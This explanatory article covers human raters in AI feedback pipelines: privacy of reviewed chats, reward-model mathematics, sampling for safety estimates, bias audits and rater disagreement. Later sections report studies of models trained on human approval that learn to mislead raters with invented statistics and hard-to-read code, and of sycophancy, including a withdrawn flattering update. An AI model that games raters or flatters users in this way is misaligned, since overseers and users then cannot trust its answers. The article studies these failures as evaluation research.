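# Human raters in AI feedback pipelines: bias and safety review, accountability and privacy

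## How a conversation reaches a human rater

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), such a model was given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and a note on the calendar. Developers therefore train the model further, on examples of good answers and on judgements of its own answers. People make many of those judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and most of us find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

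A rater is someone a company pays to judge model outputs. Companies and researchers also call raters annotators, labellers, reviewers or trainers. In a feedback pipeline, a developer collects raters' judgements and uses them to train, test or correct a model. Some of the text in the pipeline comes from prompts that staff write for the purpose, and some comes from ordinary users' conversations. A rater who reads real conversations can notice a slur or dangerous medical advice that no test would have turned up, but this also means that a stranger reads users' private messages.

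### Four kinds of rating job

In a preference comparison, the rater sees two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version that has no tie option. Developers usually keep only which answer won and discard how strongly the rater preferred it. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would score an answer.

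In scoring tasks, a rater marks one answer from a real conversation against a written scale. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters mark each answer from 1 to 7 and then respond to yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors now do similar work on ChatGPT under the codename Project Lily.

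Raters can test a model's safety without involving users. They write provocative prompts, a practice known as red-teaming, to see whether the model will produce biased, false or toxic text. The privacy risk is small, but testers can only find the failures they think to look for.

The fourth job is flagged-conversation review. Software marks a conversation as a possible danger or breach of the rules, and a person reads it to decide whether anyone should act. The reader judges the user as much as the model, and acting on the conversation requires tracing it to an account, so not every identifier can be removed. OpenAI's help page on consumer data lists four reasons authorised people may read chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out only of the last, so they cannot withhold consent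 to abuse investigations.

### One message on its way to a rater

Suppose a user types this: "I'm the only night vet in Ellenby and I've just told my boss, Martin Hale, that I'm pregnant. He has cut my shifts. Write him an email and put my number, 555-0142, at the end." The people and town are invented, but this mix of personal details is fairly ordinary.

Nearly all of it is personal data, which EU law defines as information relating to a person who has been or could be identified. The phone number is a direct identifier because it is enough to reach a person. So is the full name of Martin Hale, who is not the user. The vet never gives her own name, but "night vet", "Ellenby" and the pregnancy are indirect identifiers. Each fits many people, but together they probably fit only one.

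**Storage.** The message is first stored on the developer's servers, or on those of a company that hosts data for it, along with other data from the chat. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) uses "interaction data" to include uploaded files, voice recordings, internet address, rough location, account identifiers, stored "memories" and safety flags. If the vet deletes the conversation, OpenAI's policy is to erase it within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified the text and unlinked it from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. De-identified text can therefore remain after she deletes the conversation, and its wording may still identify her.

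**Selection.** The developer now picks conversations for review. Which ones are eligible depends largely on defaults. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues read the May 2025 policies of six US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats unless the user opts out, where that is possible. Business customers often get the opposite default. OpenAI, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, excludes their data unless they opt in. A conversation can become eligible even after a user has opted out. Christakis found at least two services where one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation.

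Before anyone reads the chat, software may remove or mask identifying details. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal information out of their training prompts, with the stated aim of keeping the model from learning it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI now runs a model called Privacy Filter on conversations before review, and that Anthropic removes account identifiers. OpenAI warns that its filter can miss uncommon identifiers. The vet's phone number and Hale's name are easy to catch, but "the only night vet in Ellenby" contains no personal name, and a filter that looks for names and numbers could leave most of it in. The developer may keep the original conversation when the redacted copy goes to review.

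Most developers buy at least some of their rating work from vendors, companies that supply raters or rating services, and a vendor may in turn hire through other firms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers, who named 28 vendors. One of these, GlobalLogic, employs some raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing subcontractors. A person who rates Google's products may therefore be employed by a subcontractor of GlobalLogic, which is itself a vendor to Google.

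The vet's text can sit on the vendor's systems as well as the developer's. EU law treats the developer as the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor as a processor, which handles the data on the developer's behalf. Christakis accepts that these contracts put real limits on vendors but finds that users typically cannot learn who may read their chats. Every extra firm adds staff and systems that could leak the text. It also further separates raters from the engineers who could fix the model, so a rater who spots something alarming may report it to a supervisor whose firm is two contracts removed from those engineers.

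The rater opens the task and sees the conversation, one or more answers, a scale and the written guidelines they must apply. The developer and vendor agree on the guidelines beforehand, and Lambert describes them as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Raters on Project Lily see no usernames, but Constantin reports that they can see a summary of the user's stored memories above the prompt, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. The summary could therefore show the rater "Ellenby" even if the filter had removed it from the message.

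**Rating.** Suppose answer A is a short, firm email asking Hale to restore the shifts, and answer B is longer, warmer and rather apologetic. The rater has to guess which one the vet would have wanted and cannot ask her. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that raters in their study had only the prompt to go on and could misread what its author meant. A good rater might also notice that neither answer mentions the law on pregnancy discrimination, but can record this only if the form allows it. Some workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed were frustrated that they could not give nuanced feedback that might have improved the tool.

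**Quality check.** Another person may then review the rater's work and see the conversation too. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained the instructions for such reviewers on OpenAI projects. Reviewers must look for signs that a rater has used a chatbot to do the job, but they must not use detection software, which the instructions call unreliable, or tell the rater which signs they found. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of Cox's sources, bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. The ban protects the ratings, and it should also protect users, since a rater who pasted the vet's message into an outside chatbot would be sharing it with a company the vet had never dealt with.

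Bad ratings are hard to spot from disagreement alone. Ouyang and colleagues' trained raters agreed about 73% of the time, so even conscientious people differ on roughly one comparison in four. One contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose. Among hundreds of raters, someone who occasionally does this will look much like someone with unusual taste.

**Use.** The judgement goes back to the developer, which can use it to train or evaluate a model. Lambert describes small contracts, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because their quality is poor, and Lambert estimates that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model. Raters therefore read some users' conversations that never affect a final model. Opting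 out later has limited effect on conversations that do go into training, because OpenAI's opt-out covers new conversations.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual method rests on a formula that *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. The reward model reads a prompt with an answer and gives the pair a single number, the reward r. The chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

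P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If the model gives the firm email a reward of 2.0 and the apologetic one 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. Rewards of 102 and 100.5 would give the same result, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

To train the reward model on the rater's choice, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given that choice, and adjusts the model to reduce it. If the rater picks A, the penalty is 0.20 and the two rewards move slightly further apart. If the rater picks B, the penalty is 1.70 and training pushes the rewards in the opposite direction, about four and a half times as strongly. An unexpected choice therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one. This is useful when the rater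 has noticed something the model's rewards did not reflect, but it also means that a careless or hostile click can do more harm than its small share of the data would suggest.

Once trained, the reward model scores new answers in place of the raters. The chatbot's model writes the answers, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely. No person needs to read these answers, so a few thousand human choices, including mistaken ones, can shape millions of later replies.

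Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for collecting human ratings with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. The contractors first wrote model answers for the system to imitate, then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking saves labour because ordering four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ordering nine yields 36. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. Most of the project's prompts came from users of OpenAI's test site. Reward models trained on some raters' rankings predicted other raters' choices about 70% of the time, not far below the rate at which raters agreed among themselves. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

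### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT had about 40 raters, but projects for OpenAI can now include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Vendors now recruit people with professional training to judge work in their own fields, and Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes start-ups worth billions that do so. Lambert finds that much of the other spending on human data now goes on writing prompts and on tasks hard enough to test the best models.

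Human preferences also make up a smaller share of the feedback than they used to. For mathematics and similar subjects, developers can check answers automatically and reward the model for correct ones, without a rater. For matters of judgement, they increasingly use AI graders, models that score other models' answers. In an early form of this, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to detect answers that broke a set of human-written rules, as *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains. Developers can also replace some of the users' words with synthetic data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a growing use of such data, including model-generated prompts.

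People may still read conversations. All five services that Christakis compared in February 2026 (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) reserve the right to have them do so. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows how developers divide the work between people and AI graders. The vet cannot tell whether a person or a program has read her message, or whether neither has.

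## How rating exposes biased and unsafe answers

When a rater marks an answer as unsafe, the rating applies only to that answer. To draw conclusions about the model, the developer also needs to know how the conversation was chosen and whether another rater would have agreed. Bias is harder to find because a biased answer can look good until someone compares it with what the model tells other people.

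### From one rating to a safety score

Developers can test a model on conversations chosen for their difficulty or on conversations drawn at random. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released that July, describes both methods. One test uses difficult conversations from real use, built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. On this test, the flagship version, Sol, followed the policy on gore about 71% of the time. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are not typical of ordinary traffic. To estimate the ordinary rate, the company drew random conversations from users who let it use their data to improve models, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write another. Software then labelled the new answers. The company estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy.

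Whoever labels answers needs a list of harms to look for. OpenAI's includes violent and nonviolent crime, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore and sexual content. A failure that fits no category goes uncounted. For example, an email for the night vet that ignores the law on pregnancy discrimination fits none of these categories, though she might lose the job because of it. The categories also change. In the July report, OpenAI merged harassment into hate and renamed "violence" as "gore", and it cautions against comparing scores across reports.

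The main score in those tests is binary, so within a category a borderline answer counts as much as a disastrous one. A severity scale separates them, but averaging the ratings can hide the difference. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 3 (likely to cause serious injury), if one answer in 100 gets a 3 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.03. The average is the same if three answers get a 1 and the rest get 0. A developer that reports only the average therefore loses that distinction, and would do better to count the 3s separately.

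Raters also disagree about whether an answer is unsafe at all. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations on 24 safety questions, where most projects would collect one to five. The raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. A small panel can hide such a split. If 25 raters call a conversation safe and 15 call it unsafe, a majority of three raters drawn at random from those 40 will call it unsafe about 31% of the time. If the split is 20 to 20, all three will agree in 23% of draws, and the developer will see no sign of the disagreement.

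Some of the disagreement comes from differences between groups of raters, but individuals are inconsistent too. Aroyo and colleagues repeated the exercise after four months, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Few rating projects seem to ask the same person again, although it is an easy way to check consistency.

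When ratings conflict or a score looks odd, someone has to read the conversations. This step, called adjudication, can overturn a finding. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.868 on hate, well below the previous model. Investigators traced the drop to users who had asked the model to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow it to do. By July, when the test had changed and the model may have changed too, the company listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000 in the merged category.

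### How many answers raters have to read

Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer once in every 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 answers will contain one on average, but the chance that all 1,000 are fine is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The sample contains at least one failure only 63% of the time:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63

Raters miss some of the failures they read. If they recognise 70% of them, the rate they can report falls from 0.001 to 0.0007, and the chance of catching even one falls to about 50%. A second rater who reads everything independently would catch 70% of what the first missed, raising recognition to 91% and the chance of catching at least one failure to 60%. This only works if the two raters miss different things, so a second rater adds very little when an answer is wrong in a way that fools most people.

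When raters find no failures in n randomly chosen answers, the same formula gives an upper bound on the model's failure rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a sample with no failures would still turn up 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large samples, p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 answers, the bound is about 0.1%, or about 0.14% if raters recognise only 70% of failures. *SignalCount* (2026), which concerns counting rare records in large collections, uses a 90% version with 2.3 in place of 3.

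Seeing no events does not make the risk zero, a classic warning that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. For a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 unsafe answers daily. A bound on the rate estimated from a sample also covers only the kind of conversation in that sample. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's alignment tests, saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

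Some harms are much rarer than one in 1,000. OpenAI estimates 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 turns has about an 8% chance of including at least one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, raters would need to read about 35,000 turns, which would take nearly 600 hours at a minute each.

This is a good reason to have software read the turns first, but software also makes mistakes, and OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. If a program wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 turns, compared with eight or nine real violations. People would still have to read the flagged turns to find the violations.

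Raters find more failures if they look where failures are likely. Suppose 1% of conversations concern medication. Raters read 500 of those and 500 others, and find 25 dangerous answers, all about medication. The failure rate in the sample is 2.5%, mostly because the raters read so many medication conversations. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives an overall rate of 0.05%, since 5% of the medication answers were dangerous and only 1% of conversations concern medication. This estimate is still uncertain. Raters found no failures in the 500 other conversations, but by the rule of three, the failure rate outside medication could still be as high as 0.6%.

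The correction requires each group's share of traffic and a random sample from every group. A set of flagged or thumbed-down conversations includes no sample of the rest, so raters can use it to learn what goes wrong, and sometimes why, but not how often.

Researchers have automated the kind of targeted testing that can still estimate a failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes software that learns where a model's failures cluster, draws more test questions from those areas, and weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same idea to harmful answers, sampling them from a substitute model and correcting for how likely the model being tested was to write them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a more modest method, which picks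 out prompts that looked fine on a first, shallow test and runs them again, because a model that answers safely once may not do so the next time.

### Finding bias with matched prompts

The model may write apologetic emails for everyone, so an apologetic email for the vet doesn't prove bias. To check for bias, a tester could remove the pregnancy from her message, keep the cut shifts, and run it a few hundred times under a woman's name and a few hundred under a man's. If the emails under the woman's name were more apologetic on average, the name must be the cause, because nothing else differed.

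Social scientists first used matched tests on people. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious job applications and got 50% more callbacks for names like Emily and Greg than for names like Lakisha and Jamal. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to ChatGPT in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone it is asked to judge, such as a job applicant.

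The OpenAI team started with about 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written in late 2023 and the first days of 2024. They removed personal details and used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. Six OpenAI models then answered as if the user had a typically male or female name, or a name associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. The models received the names through ChatGPT's memory feature or a short user profile. This was realistic enough, since ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time.

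GPT-4o compared the pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype. No human rater read the private chats for the study. Using GPT-4o limited human exposure to private text and let the researchers compare hundreds of thousands of pairs. But when they told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, it labelled nearly any difference as harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. They got more sensible results by hiding the groups and making the model work out which answer would stereotypically go to whom.

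Chance can also produce what looks like a stereotype. One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotypical pairs, which in this case leaves zero.

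By this net measure, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on random prompts for every model. Rates were higher for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality between genders or races. They also tested four models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage at which ratings can shape a model's answers. Stereotype rates afterward were roughly a third to a twelfth of what they had been. These models are old, so the rates are best treated as historical.

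To check GPT-4o's judgement, the team paid crowd workers to rate pairs of answers to prompts from public chat collections. In the gender test, which used 50 pairs, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human average was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In comparisons with White names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names. The gender rates are therefore much more trustworthy than the racial ones. Nobody checked GPT-4o on the private chats, which may differ from chats people agreed to make public.

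The company has kept the test and lists a first-person fairness evaluation among its checks on GPT-5.6. Outside researchers have also tried the design. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) tested three models' advice in Spanish, using Chilean first names and surnames that signal gender and social class. Overall effects were small and mostly not significant. In job advice, though, GPT-4o mini wrote in a more positive tone to users with high-status names, by about half a standard deviation, and a model grader judged those answers somewhat more helpful. Qwen-2.5 used a more positive tone with low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The study did not correct for the number of comparisons across models and topics, so some of these differences may be noise.

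A more serious challenge concerns the names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice through three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled race with a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation, or a version of the request in African American English, and gender with the first three of these cues.

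The type of signal used to indicate a user's race affected the models' responses more than the race it indicated. Responses to Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the type of signal was the same, while responses to the same group under different signals correlated at only 0.66. Names usually produced little or no racial gap, but dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, at least two signals produced gaps in opposite directions.

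Tonneau and colleagues calculate that a test with only one signal would differ from the majority of signals on the direction of the gap in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender, though the majority could be wrong. The models had to reply with a yes, a no or a number, so the study provides little evidence about the stereotypes in stories that OpenAI measured. It does weaken any general reassurance from a test based on names. GPT-5.2 inferred that a user was Black from a typically Black name in at most 36% of cases, and a model that does not pick up the signal has little to react to.

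Eloundou and colleagues listed writing style and choice of topic among the things their method could not detect. Real users also reveal who they are gradually, and *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how stereotypes affect answers over several turns instead of in a single request.

### When a wrong answer convinces the rater

All this assumes that raters can recognize a bad answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether training on human approval makes bad answers harder to recognize. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model training described earlier.

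The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

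The training barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
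| Programming, two simple tests standing in for a rater | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The readers had the passage, but it ran to about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. The trained model invented statistics or picked misleading quotations, and its arguments had become more consistent. Its programs became harder to read after training, and even the faulty ones tended to pass the few tests that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain the result.

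Before training, the programmers caught about 70% of wrong programs, and afterwards about 52%. If the detection rate for unsafe answers fell by the same amount, raters' chance of catching at least one case of a one-in-1,000 failure in a sample of 1,000 answers would fall from 50% to about 41%. The failure rate they reported would also drop by about a quarter, which the developer might mistake for progress.

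Later work has undermined part of this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut the passages off after about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, at least 86% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model could rarely determine the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not be used to check whether an answer was right. Training could therefore improve little except how convincing the answers sounded.

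When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that the original result was fragile and also depended on the missing text.

The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. Their replication covers only one of the three set-ups and does not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a milder fault whose effect they did not test.

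The human judgements are still evidence that people can become much worse at spotting errors when a model has learned to sound right but has little chance of being right. Developers try to avoid training models that way, and the study no longer reliably shows how often ordinary training has the same effect. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger and say it has already appeared in commercial products.

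### Approval as a reward for flattery

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. The reward formula shows how a small preference for such answers could spread. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model fits this by scoring the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This bonus is small, but it applies to every prompt where flattery is possible, and further training pushes the chatbot to flatter each time. Other traits may earn a bonus too. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or long.

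Paid raters are partly protected from flattery because it is aimed at someone else. A rater reading the vet's chat has no particular reason to enjoy praise of the vet's email, but may still reward it when trying to guess what the vet would like. Users who click thumbs-up on their own conversations lack this protection. Chandna and colleagues attribute the known commercial cases to training on users' feedback. Such training was among the suspected causes of the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

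As with bias, a single answer may not reveal sycophancy. If a user prefers plan A and the model recommends plan A, the advice may simply be good. To check, a tester can reverse the stated preference and ask again. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this flipped 94.8% of responses to the opposite view. The analysis began with queries that had already drawn sycophantic answers, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It does show that the user's opinion can decide the answer, which a rater who saw only one version couldn't detect.

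Developers can reduce all of these errors with extra effort. Rating guidelines can require raters to check the facts before they judge the tone, and to score the two separately. More time should help, since the readers in Wen's study used all three minutes they were given. Better raters should help too, since the correct answers in the reading task came from panels of three to five people with no time limit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of seeming correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors fooled people far less often.

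Raters can also use tools, such as a second model that criticises the answer, a debate between two models, or software that writes test cases. Wen and colleagues note that most of these tools have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors. In their study, experienced programmers who could run the code still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The study did not vary the raters' skill or time, so it cannot show how much more skill or time would have helped.

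At ten minutes an answer, careful checking would take 500 hours to produce the 3,000 clean ratings needed for a 0.1% upper bound. Developers will be tempted to save their experts for answers that cheaper raters or software have already flagged, but those answers are unlikely to include a convincing error. Experts would also need to read a random sample of the answers that passed, so that the developer could estimate how much its ordinary raters miss.

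## How the choice of raters changes the verdict

In one test conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they got back. Of 104 US raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) report in *Intersectionality in AI Safety* that 70% of the Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. If a developer had picked three of the 25 White raters at random, at least two would have called the reply unsafe about 29% of the time. With three of the 23 Black raters, the figure would have been about 79%.

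Developers use ratings to find and remove bias, but an unrepresentative panel can add bias to those ratings. Even in a test with matched prompts, someone has to decide which differences between the answers are harmful. A filter trained on the White raters' labels would probably let the lynching reply through. Raters can also be too quick to object. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Halevy and colleagues on how bias against African American English spreads from raters' labels into hate speech detectors.

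### Mistakes, unclear guidelines and different values

Raters can disagree because someone misunderstood the task, the guidelines do not cover the case, or they hold different values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these causes apart using part of DICES, a public set of chatbot conversations with many safety ratings each. For each rater, they trained a simple model to predict that person's labels from what a conversation contained, such as a false claim or a refusal. They then compared each model's rules with those of a model trained on experts' labels.

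Some raters had evidently misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the chatbot's reply. They marked conversations unsafe because of what the user had said, even when the reply was fine. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts called such replies safe, but the guidelines left the matter open, so it's hard to say these raters were wrong.

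Oesterling and colleagues also found that different groups of raters judged safety differently. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot spoke warmly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the conversation unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

Better training can correct raters' misunderstandings, and clearer guidelines can cover cases the old ones missed, but neither will settle a difference of values. Gaps in the guidelines are also hard to separate from differences of values. For example, to write a rule about when a chatbot may change the subject, someone must decide whether it may let a harmful remark pass, and that person's values then affect every label that follows the rule.

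The method infers reasons from patterns in the labels, so it can attribute a label to the wrong reason. A rater who skipped the instructions might produce the same labels as one who thinks a chatbot should refuse to continue any such conversation. The 43,050 ratings in the analysis include those of 19 people whom DICES's creators had excluded for poor work, so some of the apparent misunderstanding may be carelessness.

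### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same label. The raw percentage can be misleading when most answers are safe. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 conversations:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 conversations, which sounds good. But each of them says "safe" 90% of the time, and two people handing out labels at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

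κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The low score makes sense here because the raters agreed on only five of the 15 conversations that at least one of them called unsafe. If each had called half the conversations unsafe and they had still disagreed on ten, kappa would have been 0.80. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of unsafe answers is therefore risky.

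Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For larger groups, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also works with graded scales and missing ratings. It falls below zero when raters disagree more than chance would predict.

A low agreement score cannot show whether the raters were careless or had different values, and a high score may only mean that they share a blind spot. A review, *The Consensus Trap* (2026), argues that pursuing high scores leads projects to remove the raters or labels that differ from the rest. Even careful screening carries this risk. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, an earlier version of their analysis, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) screened the DICES raters for people who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer,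 or worked suspiciously fast or slowly. Someone then checked each suspect's answers by hand, a sensible safeguard, but a sincere rater with unusual views would still have come under suspicion.

### DICES and its raters

Aroyo, Taylor and their colleagues built DICES so that each conversation would have enough ratings to compare groups of raters. They drew the conversations from a collection of 8,000 in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

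| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in India and the US | 123, all in the US |
| Raters excluded as unreliable | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 123, or 104 after exclusions |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Workload | A subset for each rater | All 350 for every rater |

DICES-990 combines Aroyo and colleagues' two rounds of rating. In the second round, pairs of Indian raters differed from each other about twice as much as pairs of US raters did. A company that moves its rating work to another country could therefore change its safety scores without changing the model.

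The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and policy breaches such as promoting a brand. A "yes" to any of them made the whole reply unsafe, so a reply that promoted a brand got the same label as one that incited hatred. In DICES-350, raters called replies unsafe 33% of the time.

A safety expert also labeled each of the 350 conversations, and a pool of five experts checked those labels. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The experts came from the staff who write the rating guidelines, which may help explain why they saw more violations.

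### Race, gender and age in combination

Homan and colleagues pooled both sets, giving them 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations. Simple group averages could have misled them, because some people are strict about everything and some raters saw worse conversations than others. They used a multilevel model, which estimates how strict each rater is and how unsafe each conversation tends to seem, and then adds the effects of demographic traits:

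tendency to say "unsafe" = rater + conversation + race + gender + age + education + (race × gender) + (race × age) + …

The terms in brackets allow a trait to matter more in one group than in another. The effect of gender alone was small and uncertain, at 0.20 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.59. For race or ethnicity alone, every group's interval included zero, the value that would indicate no difference from White raters.

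Some combinations of gender and ethnicity mattered more. The term for East Asian women was −0.78 (−1.46 to −0.13), and the term for South Asian women was 0.50 (−0.07 to 1.08). These estimates imply that, on a typical conversation from the first round, a White man would say "unsafe" about 9% of the time, a White woman 12%, an East Asian woman 3% and a South Asian woman 33%. These figures are rough because the intervals are wide. Nearly all the South Asian raters lived in India, so the model cannot separate ethnicity from country.

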